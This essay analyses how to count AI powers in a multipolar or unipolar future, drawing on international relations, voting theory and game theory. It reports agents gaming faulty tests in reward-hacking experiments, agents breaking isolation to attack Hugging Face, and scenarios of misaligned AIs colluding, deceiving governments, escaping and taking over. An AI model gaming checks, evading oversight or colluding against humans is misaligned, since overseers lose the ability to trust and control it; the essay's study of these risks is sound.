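AI systems that share an origin will not necessarily act alike. In 17 experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass all the tests. The instructions forbade tricks. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned whatever answer the faulty test expected. Vaid reports 20,111 agents in all, but this total depends on how agents are counted, since 408 agents that worked through three rounds count as 1,224.

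Most of the agents were instances of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat that the automatic checker had accepted, 94% cheated too. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw one in the record still cheated.

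Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, all running on this model, and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the next problem, every agent followed the rule.

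Each network contained a single model lineage. Counted by behaviour, it was one AI at the start, two within a few rounds as the agents split into cheaters and non-cheaters, and one again on the next problem. Anyone who counts AIs by behaviour therefore has to specify the time and circumstances. The agents had seen different things, so the split does not show that they had different values. Two copies in the same position would probably have acted much alike. Identical weights made the network easy to divide, because an example that could influence one agent could influence any of them.

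But models from more than one lineage were susceptible to bad examples. All the OpenAI models that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two open models from other developers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not; it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

An incident in July 2026 gives a larger and messier example. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 of them made contact and that about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face.

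Agents came and went over several days, and at the height of the attack the great majority of those still in contact were taking part, so the 500 that did not take part should not all be counted as refusals. The agents also ran on more than one model. In a summary of the inquiry, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal OpenAI model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is better evidence that agents with a common origin can act together in large numbers than that they will split. Still, knowing which models were running would not have been enough to predict the figure of 700, because it also depended on which agents found each other and when.

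OpenAI was formally the only controller, but it had not authorised the attack. Over those few days, counting companies would have given a total of one, counting models at least two, and counting attacking instances about 700.

### Chinese models in American companies

Models of the same lineage can also have different controllers in ordinary business. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then download such an "open-weight" model, alter it and run it on their own computers. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) identifies the committees' three examples as the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

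Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States. One of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb has no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. Alibaba cannot switch off weights that Airbnb has already downloaded, and it does not decide what Airbnb uses them for. An American company therefore controls systems of Chinese lineage. If a hundred American companies did the same, a hundred controllers would share one lineage. A forecaster who measured Chinese power by the spread of Chinese models would count all of these systems on China's side, even though American companies controlled them.

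That forecaster would be partly right. Alibaba decides whether to publish the next version, and Fortune reported in August 2026 that Chinese officials might be debating whether to deny foreigners the most advanced models. Airbnb controls the copies it has, but Alibaba and the Chinese government have more say over how the lineage develops.

A model's origin may also affect what it does. In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee warned that Chinese models manipulate some answers and suppress others. In their November report, they add that these models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. These judgments come from politicians who want American companies to stop using the models, but what they describe could include a secret loyalty that survives a customer's fine-tuning.

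Cursor's Composer 2 is harder to assign to a lineage. According to the China Select Committee, its developer, Anysphere, reportedly built it on an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has been accused of distilling American systems on a large scale. If both claims are true, an American company controls a model built on a Chinese one that learned partly from American models. Composer 2 would belong to Moonshot's lineage if models are classified by the origin of their weights, but it might behave more like the American models. Only testing the models could show whether it does.

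The same arrangement could exist with far more powerful AI. Suppose a developer published the weights of a superintelligent model, and fifty governments each ran a copy that obeyed that government. There would be one lineage and fifty controllers, and copies might be used on opposite sides of a war. If the developer had secretly trained the model to be loyal to the developer, and no government had discovered this, the developer would be the only controller, even though each government believed it controlled its own copy.

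## When several actors count as one

Separate governments or AIs can bind themselves to one another so tightly that they behave as a single power. If fifty governments each command a superintelligence but always act together, a forecaster has to decide whether to count them as fifty poles or one.

Scholars of international relations had the same problem with alliances. *Bipolarity and Bipolarization in the Cold War Era* (Rapkin, Thompson and Christopherson, 1979) distinguishes "polarity", the distribution of power among states, from "polarization", the tendency of states to cluster around the most powerful ones. Its indexes for 1948 to 1973 show that military power remained bipolar throughout, but clustering declined from high to moderate to low, and by 1972 the indexes no longer showed any. This decline fits with France's withdrawal of its forces from NATO's joint command in 1966, the fighting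 between Chinese and Soviet troops on their border in 1969, and Richard Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972.

Europe in early 1914 had at least five great powers in two blocs. Italy belonged to one bloc, but stayed neutral when war broke out and joined the other side in 1915. Someone who had counted each bloc as a single pole would have been wrong about which side Italy would fight on.

A world of many AIs could divide into two rival alliances, as Europe had by 1914. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge argues that an AI with a small lead might beat any single rival but lose to several at once, so its rivals would have a reason to join forces. In multiplayer strategy games such as Civilization, these alliances shift for a while and then usually settle into two evenly matched camps. Millidge concedes that the effect is stronger in games than in history, because players can talk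 instantly and mostly care only about winning. If ten AIs did form two camps, they would count as two actors if each camp held together firmly enough, and otherwise as ten.

### A treaty, shared values or a moral code

A singleton needs a single decision-making agency at the top, but Bostrom uses "agency" broadly. *Superintelligence* discusses how a multipolar world could become a singleton by treaty. His earlier essay on singletons includes two other cases, in which everyone comes to share the same values or follow the same moral code. Each of the three cases could be described as one agency or as many agents who agree.

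A treaty turns its signatories into a single agency only if it sets up an enforcer that none of them can resist. Bostrom calls the League of Nations and the United Nations the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, but the UN falls well short of this standard. Its Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise force, but each of the five permanent members can veto these decisions, so the council cannot act against the states that could do the most damage.

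The idea behind shared values is that all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept fundamentally the same goals. On Bostrom's account, the values and everyone who holds them would together form the agency. As with copies of one AI model, this works only if everyone wants the same outcome, and even then they may disagree about how to reach it. Shared values remove many reasons to fight, but they don't give anyone the power to enforce a decision. If two governments both wanted to end malaria, each could insist on using the only suitable laboratory for a different vaccine, and their shared goal would not settle which vaccine came first.

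The moral code comes closer, because it includes a way to enforce itself. Bostrom imagines a code that requires followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Suppose each follower loses 3 units a year by obeying the code and gains 10 units times the share of others who follow it. If 20% of others follow the code, a new follower gains 2 units and loses 3, so nobody joins out of self-interest. At 40%, the gain is 4 units, which exceeds the loss. The code therefore tends to spread to everyone once more than 30% follow it, provided followers can tell who is obeying it.

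To count as a singleton, the code must also coordinate the world's behaviour. A code that only forbade theft and murder wouldn't do this, because everyone would still pursue separate projects. Even a detailed code wouldn't cover every case. If its followers disagreed about whether it allowed mining on the Moon, somebody would have to rule on it. A code that provided for a judge and required all its followers to enforce the judge's rulings would be much like an ordinary government.

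### Four tests

Four questions help to separate one agency from many agents who agree:

1. Can a member leave and survive as an independent power?
2. Is conflict between members a live possibility?
3. Do the members enforce joint decisions together, even against one of their own?
4. Are their joint choices consistent, as the choices of a single agent would be?

Whether several actors count as one depends on whether they are an alliance, a federation or a pair of merged AIs. "Merged" here means that a common successor has taken over all the AIs' hardware and neither original is still running.

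| | An alliance (NATO) | A federation (the United States) | Two merged AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can members leave? | Yes, with a year's notice | Not on their own; eleven states tried and lost a war | No, unless a hidden copy survives |
| Is conflict a live possibility? | For some pairs, such as Greece and Turkey | Hardly, at present | Only if the successor splits into factions |
| Is enforcement joint? | No; each government decides what to contribute | Yes, through federal courts, police and troops | Yes; one system commands everything |
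| Are joint choices consistent? | Often not | Not always | It depends on how the designers combined the two goals |

NATO is better counted as one power per member than as a single power. Nearly all its members want to stay, and most could not imagine fighting each other. But the treaty lets each government decide what help to send if another member is attacked, and in 1996 Greece and Turkey came close to fighting over an uninhabited islet. The United States counts as one power rather than fifty. When Arkansas defied a court order to desegregate a school in 1957, President Eisenhower sent in the army and Arkansas gave way.

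The answer to the first question depends on what members can do in practice, regardless of their legal rights. The Soviet constitution gave every republic the right to secede, but for decades no republic could have used it. Then, in 1991, all fifteen became independent. The Soviet Union would have passed the test for most of its history and failed it within a few months, so a count of poles that assumes a federation will hold together can quickly go out of date.

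Passing one test is not enough for a coalition to count as one pole. Nobody expects Norway and Sweden to go to war, for example, but each has its own government and could adopt a policy the other disliked. The first three tests together seem sufficient, since a group whose members can't leave, don't fight and jointly enforce their decisions will confront outsiders as a unit. The fourth matters more for predicting what the group will do with its power. Krauthammer counted the United States as one pole even though governments often reverse their decisions.

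### How three sensible members can choose in circles

Coalitions can make inconsistent choices even when every member is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, described how this happens under majority voting. Suppose three governments jointly own a superintelligence and vote on what it should work on next.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
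|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | Defence | Medicine | Space |
| Government B | Medicine | Space | Defence |
| Government C | Space | Defence | Medicine |

A and C prefer defence to medicine, so defence wins that vote two to one. A and B prefer medicine to space, so medicine wins the second vote. A single agent with those preferences would also prefer defence to space. But B and C prefer space to defence, so space wins the third vote and the coalition's preferences form a cycle.

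This could waste a lot of time. If the AI is working on defence and every change of project wastes a month, the governments could vote to switch to space, then to medicine, and then back to defence. They would have lost three months and be where they started, although a majority approved every step. They could prevent this by holding only two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, but then the order of the votes decides the result. If the first vote is between medicine and space, defence wins in the end. If it is between defence and medicine, space wins. Whoever sets the order can get their favourite, so a coalition that looks like three equal partners may have one member who decides what the AI works on.

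If three members each rank three options at random, a cycle appears about 6% of the time, in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings. Cycles will be rarer among members with similar interests. Random rankings produce cycles more often when there are more members and more options.

### When no one gains by leaving

A coalition can last because its members cannot leave or because none of them would gain by leaving. Game theorists describe the second case with the idea of the *core*. A division of the coalition's total is in the core if no member or smaller group could do better on its own.

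Suppose three powers would have 120 units of resources a year if they merged. Any two could secure 60 between them without the third, and one alone could secure 10. If all three merge and take 40 each, a pair that left would have 60 units instead of 80, and a single member that left would have 10 instead of 40. No member or pair would gain by leaving, so the equal division is in the core.

Now suppose that any two could overpower the third and seize much of what it owns, so that a pair can secure 90. Under the equal division, A and B could leave and take 45 each. No other division would hold either. Each of the three pairs would need at least 90, or 270 in total, but adding up the pairs counts each member's share of the 120 twice, which gives only 240. The core is therefore empty, meaning that two of them could always do better under another deal. For example, C, left with 10 units, could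 offer B 50 to change sides and keep 40 for itself. A, now left out, could then offer C 45.

In this example, the core is empty if a pair can secure more than 80 units, or two-thirds of the total. Three equal AIs would therefore find it hardest to stay together when attack is easy, since two of them could then profit by turning on the third. With only two AIs, if merging gives them more in total than they would have separately, they can always divide the gain so that both come out ahead.

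The terms may also need to change as members grow stronger. In the first example, where a pair can secure 60, A would have a reason to leave if it became able to secure 50 alone but its share stayed at 40. A division of 50 for A and 35 each for B and C would keep all three in. AIs that improve quickly might have to renegotiate often, and a voluntary coalition could break up if one round of bargaining failed. A common successor avoids this danger because no separate members remain to renegotiate, which may be its main attraction for AIs that don't trust each other's future selves.

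### Adding two goals together

The designers of a common successor must decide what it should want. A standard approach gives each party's goal a numerical weight and adds them up. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that this is the only possible form under a few conditions. Each party must be consistent in its choices among gambles, so that a number called its *utility* can measure how much it values each outcome. The group must be consistent in the same way, and whenever every member is indifferent between two gambles, the group must be indifferent too. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For two parties it is

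w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the parties' utilities and w₁ and w₂ are the weights.

The three governments could escape their voting cycle by scoring each option and adding up the weighted scores. Suppose A gives defence 10 points, medicine 6 and space 0. B gives medicine 10, space 4 and defence 0, while C gives space 10, defence 5 and medicine 0. These points match the rankings in the table. With equal weights, medicine gets 16 points, defence 15 and space 14. There is no cycle because three numbers always have an order. If C has twice the weight of the others, space wins with 24 points, followed by defence with 20 and medicine with 16.

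The hard part is agreeing on the weights. A could multiply all its points by ten without changing its preferences, and would then win every time unless the others reduced its weight to match. In practice, bargaining strength probably determines the weights. Millidge suggests that AIs stuck in a stalemate would naturally agree to share the universe in proportion to their power on Earth.

### When the partners disagree about the facts

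Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the odds. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) drops that assumption. It considers two parties, such as a couple with a household robot or two nations with a powerful AI, who build a machine to act for both of them. They have different goals and different beliefs, and each knows what the other believes. They want a *Pareto optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other.

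Critch proved that such a machine must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. It must also change the parties' weights as it learns about the world. At each step it chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

w₁ and w₂ are the weights that the parties agreed on at the start. P₁ is the probability that the first party's beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions, and E₁ is the utility that those beliefs now predict for the first party. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for the second party. The party whose beliefs better predicted the observations gains influence at the other's expense.

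In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split a cake between them or give all of it to one of them. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint rather than a green one, and Bob is 90% sure of the opposite. They could tell the robot always to split the cake, which gives them 20 each. Or they could tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Each then expects 90% of 30, which is 27, so both prefer this bet to sharing.

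The formula produces the bet from equal starting weights. If the camera shows red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice everything then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting the cake scores 0.5 × 20 = 10. With fixed weights, the robot would ignore the tint. It would always split the cake if Alice's share of the weight were between one-third and two-thirds, and always give her everything if her share were higher. No fixed weights could give both of them an expected 27.

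If the robot looked at a second cake and again saw red, and both owners had expected the two readings to be independent, Alice's weight would grow to 81 times Bob's, and the robot would serve her almost exclusively. Bob agreed to this when he thought it unlikely, but now he would gain by taking his robot back, if he still had one. An efficient merger between parties with different beliefs gives the party that predicted badly a strong reason to leave, so it may need to make leaving impossible.

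A forecaster who assumes that a merged AI will keep pursuing an even compromise could thus be badly wrong. But the machine doesn't have the inconsistency of the three voting governments. Critch shows that it behaves exactly like a single agent with an unusual belief. This agent believes that an unseen coin settled, before anything else happened, whether Alice's beliefs about the world and her goals are the right ones, or Bob's are. Each observation is evidence about how the coin landed. The machine may work for Alice on Tuesday and for Bob on Wednesday, but it follows the same rule throughout.

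This may matter less for superintelligent AIs, which might have few disagreements left to bet on if they could examine all of each other's evidence. Critch's proof assumes that the parties still disagree after taking each other's opinions into account. AIs might also lie about their beliefs to get better terms, a problem that Critch leaves for later work. Pareto optimality also doesn't guarantee a deal that both parties would accept. A machine that served only Alice would be Pareto optimal, but Bob would do better to refuse and build his own.

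### The merger in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes two rival AIs that replace themselves with one. In the ending where the United States and China keep racing, the American AI, Agent-5, and its weaker Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, have both become misaligned by early 2028, with somewhat different goals. They secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Each then persuades its own side that the other side is building terrible weapons, and their governments give them more and more control over the armed forces.

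In 2029 the AIs propose peace. They will design a new AI together, Consensus-1, to replace them both, and its goal is supposed to be for both countries to flourish. Under international monitoring, America replaces all its chips running Agent-5 with new ones running Consensus-1, and China does the same with the chips running its own AI. Consensus-1 has inherited a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs, but the humans believe that they have ended an arms race. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone.

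In 2028 the two AIs count as an alliance under the four tests. Each has its own data centres and weapons, and either could abandon the deal. In *AI 2027* they compromise to avoid fighting each other, so conflict between them is still possible. By the end of 2029 neither exists as an independent power, and Consensus-1 "has no rival". It passes the first three tests easily. The story doesn't specify how Consensus-1 combines the two AIs' goals, so it could follow a fixed weighted sum or the kind of policy Critch describes.

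The exchange of chips is the dangerous part, because either side might cheat halfway through. *AI 2027* suggests that the exchange would discourage this. If one side breaks the deal when 30% of its machines have changed over, it has to fight that 30% as well as all of its opponent's machines. If each side started with 100 units of strength, the cheater would have 70 against 130. Hiding data centres would also become riskier over time, because the new AIs on a country's own territory would search for them.

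The protection is weaker if the sides are unequal. In the story's account of 2027, American companies have 70% of the world's computing power and China has 10%. If those shares are a rough measure of strength, America would still have 49 units after changing over 30% of its machines, against 31 for China and the changed machines combined. It would keep its advantage until about 43%, when the two sides would have 40 units each. The AIs would need another safeguard until then, perhaps having the stronger side change over first.

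In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds the deal implausible, partly because the two AIs are so unequal and partly because it would be hard to negotiate. Gatlen also thinks advanced AIs may worry about whether their successors will share their goals. That worry should be greater when a rival has helped design the successor. But a weaker AI that can do enormous damage before it loses may have more bargaining power than its computing power alone would give it. The deal seems possible but far from certain, and some forecasters who expect several superintelligences still expect one outcome because they think such bargains will be easy.

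Millidge classifies *AI 2027* as "AI monotheism", the view that a single AI ends up controlling everything. Millidge describes the racing AIs as merging and forming a coalition, and also as splitting the world between them. But if the two AIs had kept separate territories, each could later have attacked the other, and there would have been two poles. The label fits because a single AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both.

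AI Futures' later story *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) has both kinds of outcome. Two American companies merge, and one of them, NeuroMorph, no longer exists as a separate company that could leave. Its shareholders receive 40% of the combined company, which adopts the other company's AI as its only leading model.

In the same story, the Chinese AI Deep-1 and a stolen copy of Agent-4 carry out something like a "corporate merger" of their own in October. They mix hundreds of thousands of their instances throughout the Chinese company's systems so that neither can betray the other. But within weeks the company freezes its copies of Agent-4, while Deep-1 keeps running as Deep-2 and Agent-4 escapes to computers elsewhere. By December the two are still allies, but they bargain for separate shares of outer space. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and an American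 AI that serves the United States and its allies gets the other 25%. The three also build a Consensus-1, which here only enforces the deal and leaves all three in existence. The October merger was therefore an alliance, since each partner could survive without the other.

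## Having the most capability and being in control

In the AI Futures story, Deep-2 ends up with half of outer space, twice as much as either of the other two AIs. It is the richest of the three, but it cannot give the others orders. Forecasters who call a future unipolar because one actor is far ahead are describing capability. To claim that the actor is in control, they also need to know what everyone else could do to resist.

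An actor with the largest share of some resource may still be unable to dominate, and an actor able to dominate may not have effective control. An actor is able to dominate if it would succeed if it tried to take over the world, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. In 2000 the United States had by far the largest share of military power but could not dominate. Despite its lead, it was at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years after the Cold War, by Monteiro's count. Between 1945 and 1949 it may have been able to dominate, but it did not try.

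A small actor can also have a lot of power over one thing. In 2019 the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government kept it from selling them to China. The Netherlands could do this even though it had a tiny share of the world's economy and armed forces, and China had eighty times its population.

### Shares and votes

The *effective number* turns unequal shares into an equivalent number of equal actors. If the shares s₁, s₂ and so on add up to 1, it is

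1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Four actors with a quarter each give an effective number of 1 / (4 × 0.0625) = 4. If one of them grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the effective number falls to about 1.9. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Depending on how other countries divide the remaining 18%, the effective number of countries is between 1.8 and 1.9.

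This formula ignores how the actors make decisions. The *Banzhaf index*, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, takes the decision rule into account. It is based on every coalition that could win a vote. An actor is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that actor. Each actor's index is the number of times it is critical, divided by the total for all actors.

Suppose A has 51% of the votes, B has 29% and C has 20%, and more than half are needed to win. Four coalitions can win: A alone, A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is the only critical member of each, so its index is 100%. The effective number, calculated from the shares, is 1 / (0.2601 + 0.0841 + 0.04), or about 2.6, so by that measure this is a world of two or three powers, even though A decides every vote.

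If A loses two points and the shares become 49, 30 and 21, the effective number barely changes. But A now needs a partner. Any two actors can outvote the third, so each has a voting power index of one-third, even though C's share is less than half of A's.

Real voting bodies can work like this. In 1965 Banzhaf described the board of Nassau County, New York, where six representatives had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes and a motion needed 16. Any two of the three representatives with the most votes could pass a motion. The other three had a sixth of the votes between them but could never change a result.

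Now suppose two powers have 90% and 10% of the world's military strength, and the weaker one has a credible deterrent: it could do unbearable damage even after a surprise attack, and the stronger power believes it would. The effective number is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, which is close to unipolar. But neither power can impose a change that the other would fight to prevent. They can make such a change only together, so each has an index of 50%.

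| Shares | What it takes to win | Effective number | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51, 29, 20 | More than half | 2.6 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 49, 30, 21 | More than half | 2.7 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 51, 29, 20 | At least two-thirds | 2.6 | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 90, 10 | Both must agree | 1.2 | 50%, 50% |

War has no formal voting rule, so a forecaster has to estimate what share of military strength is enough to win, as well as the share each side holds. 51% of the world's military strength may be enough to overpower everyone else if attack is easy, but even 90% may not be if defence is easy. The share needed can also change while the shares held stay much the same. If the stronger power learned to stop every missile, the weaker one's index would fall from 50% to zero.

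A deterrent also works only for some issues. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but few people would believe the same threat over who gets to mine an asteroid. The stronger power could therefore share control of Earth with the other power and control space alone. Deterrence also lets a power block changes without necessarily letting it make them. If the two powers disagree about how to handle a shared problem, such as a pandemic that started in a third country, each can stop the other's plan, so neither can carry out its own.

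### How close the leading models are

Several companies now have models of nearly the same ability. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI soon released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts it and Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

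The same two lead a second index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra just behind Fable 5.2, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. Models that anyone can download are further behind, at least in cybersecurity. In that field, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, put the best of them level with the top closed models of six or seven months earlier.

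The ranking of the most capable AI models is uncertain and can change. In early November, Bogaart and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

These scores can't go into the formula for the effective number, because they are positions on a scale, not shares of a total. They are also weak evidence of control. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. For now, three companies have leading models of similar capability, and none of the three can dominate the other two, let alone the governments they answer to.

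### From many powers to one

A close race today would not rule out a singleton later. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how a "second transition" could produce one. Machine superintelligence might arrive while several powers are about level, so that none gains a decisive advantage from it. A later technological jump could then give one of them that advantage. For example, the first superhuman minds might be software copies of human brains, running much faster than the originals. Several countries could have these copies for years before one country used them to design an artificial mind far more capable than any of the copies.

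Bostrom also suggests that large organisations might become easier to run. A company or an empire now must spend a lot supervising people who have their own interests, which limits how big it can usefully grow. An organisation of copies that all wanted the same outcome would need much less supervision. The largest power could then absorb the others without becoming unmanageable.

Different growth rates could have a similar effect without any sudden jump. Suppose A and B start level, and A doubles its strength every twelve months while B takes fifteen. After ten years A has doubled ten times and B eight times, so A is four times as strong. The split is 80 to 20, and the effective number has fallen from 2 to about 1.5. If B keeps a credible deterrent, there are still two controllers. This could continue for decades as the shares became more lopsided, but A would become the only controller if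 it found a way to disable B's weapons.

A forecaster who predicts "multipolar in 2035" and one who predicts "unipolar in 2100" may therefore agree completely.

### A monopoly on violence

In the debate over AI, *military unipolarity* means something like a worldwide monopoly on violence. Whoever held it would prevent wars and stop anyone else from building a more powerful AI. Other countries might keep their sovereignty over everything else, so it would not quite be a world government. The United States in 2000 would not count, because it could not have disarmed Russia or China.

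There are several routes to it:

- The major powers could agree to disarm and hand enforcement to AIs that they all trust. The treaty would be stable only if a government that changed its mind could not switch off the surveillance on its own territory, so the AIs would need more force than the humans could resist.
- The United States and China could fight a war, after which the winner disarmed everyone else. It might leave the loser its sovereignty, as the United States did with Japan after the Second World War.
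- A misaligned AI could take over.
- Without any further progress in AI, ordinary wars could create a lasting hegemony, or nations could become so friendly that a war between great powers was as hard to imagine as one between France and Germany is today.

Nuclear weapons are a problem on the peaceful route as well. All nine nuclear powers would have to give them up, perhaps in return for a larger share of the world's future wealth. If one refused, the others would need either a perfect defence or some way to disable its arsenal, such as bee-sized drones that cut every missile's wires at once. If it kept its arsenal, it might still be able to block the others on anything it was willing to fight over.

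None of these routes requires superintelligence. A very large number of AIs about as capable as human experts might be enough, especially if the nuclear powers cooperated. In that case, the single pole would exist before superintelligence, and whoever held that position would decide whether anyone built it.

The main argument for expecting military unipolarity is that the alternative has to last forever. Hostile powers would have to keep missiles pointed at one another while their AIs improved, and none could ever gain enough of a lead to disarm the rest and then choose to do it. If the chance of one power disarming the rest is 1% a year, and the result is permanent, the chance that it will have happened is about 40% after fifty years, 63% after a century and 95% after three centuries.

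But this assumes the annual chance stays the same. If it began at 1% and halved every decade, as rivals learned to manage their relations, the total chance would never exceed about 18%. People who expect many poles to last can point to species of plankton that have coexisted for a very long time, and to European states that have survived as rivals since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. People who expect one pole reply that the Holy Roman Empire had about 300 largely self-governing territories in 1648, and about seven countries now occupy the same land. But a trend toward fewer powers doesn't show that only one will remain, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193.

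The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar forecast in 1951. He wrote that by the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, humanity would have died out, returned to barbarism after losing most of its population, or united under one government with a monopoly on major weapons. But in 2000, rival states with nuclear arsenals were still at peace. People who discuss military unipolarity disagree about what Russell got wrong.

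One explanation is that military technology stopped advancing as fast as Russell had reason to expect. Hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons in 2000, and nobody could reliably shoot down the missiles that carried them. If this is what kept the peace, AI might end it by speeding up invention again. On this view Russell's forecast was reasonable, and there was perhaps an even chance that either a nuclear war or something close to a world government would come before the century ended.

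The opposing explanation is that Russell misjudged people. He expected an atomic war once the Soviet Union had a considerable store of bombs, and his prediction did not depend on any new invention. The Soviet Union built its store, but the war did not come. Leaders on both sides came to see a nuclear war as unwinnable, and in 1972 they agreed to limit their missile defences to keep it that way. If rivals can maintain a balance on purpose, rivals with advanced AI might be able to do so too.

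Both explanations may be partly right, since the agreement on missile defences was easier to keep while good defences were hard to build. A third reply is that Russell was nearly right, because one country did dominate the world by 2000. But Russell predicted a monopoly on weapons, and the American lead has since shrunk without anyone defeating the United States.

### Controlling a few things, or for a limited time

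A monopoly on violence is control over one subject. Any claim about polarity needs to specify a *scope*, meaning the decisions and territory it covers, and a *duration*. A single pole might decide who may own weapons but have no say over taxes, schools or religion, and it might last ten years or indefinitely.

Two proposals for a "night watchman" show how narrow the scope could be. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized. Such a state protects people from violence and theft and does almost nothing else.

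*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) applies this to relations between countries. The leading powers would together build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to keep the peace. It would prevent invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, but leave ordinary murders to the police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would tell Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy its weapons without hurting anyone.

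The watchman would also have to stop anyone from building a rival AI strong enough to defeat it. It would keep improving itself so that other AIs could safely become more capable too. It would also stop countries from claiming large parts of outer space too early. The proposal compares such a claim to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gave the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole galaxy outside the Earth. The other powers would not have realised how much they were giving up, and they had no right to bargain on behalf of people living now.

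Whether this watchman is a singleton depends on what "could" means in Bostrom's definition. The watchman could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, as the definition requires. A singleton must also be something that "could" control taxation and the allocation of territory. The watchman would be strong enough to set every country's taxes, but its designers would have built it not to. It is a singleton if "could" refers only to strength, and arguably not if "could" also depends on what the watchman would ever be willing to do.

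The proposal treats the watchman as transitional. The major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus, and countries could voluntarily form a world government. The rules for amending it should not name the United States or China, because those countries may matter much less in a hundred years. But a ban on war would influence whatever came next. Countries now negotiate knowing that they could fight if the talks fail, and a reader who commented on the proposal pointed out that if war is no longer an option, a great deal depends on what replaces it. Existing property rights might be enough on Earth, but they don't settle who owns the stars.

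If China and the United States couldn't agree on a single watchman, each might build its own. The Chinese watchman would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one would oversee everyone else. The number of poles would depend on what happened when the two disagreed. If the American watchman tried to prevent an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese one could stop it, there would be two poles, even though both had promised to keep the peace.

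*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research group Forethought, extends the idea to other stars. It starts from the problem of distance. If someone conquered a distant galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and by then they could do little about it. Even if every star system could defend itself against invasion, a single reckless one might still harm the rest. It could waste the resources of whole galaxies in a race to claim more, create suffering on an enormous scale, or, if physics allows it, set off a process that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path.

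Forethought therefore wants every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a superintelligent watchman. The watchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage over the colony the probe founded. It would enforce a short universal code against theft, astronomical suffering and the destruction of the universe, and would stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of the watchman. It might also enforce contracts between distant colonies and collect a tax. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

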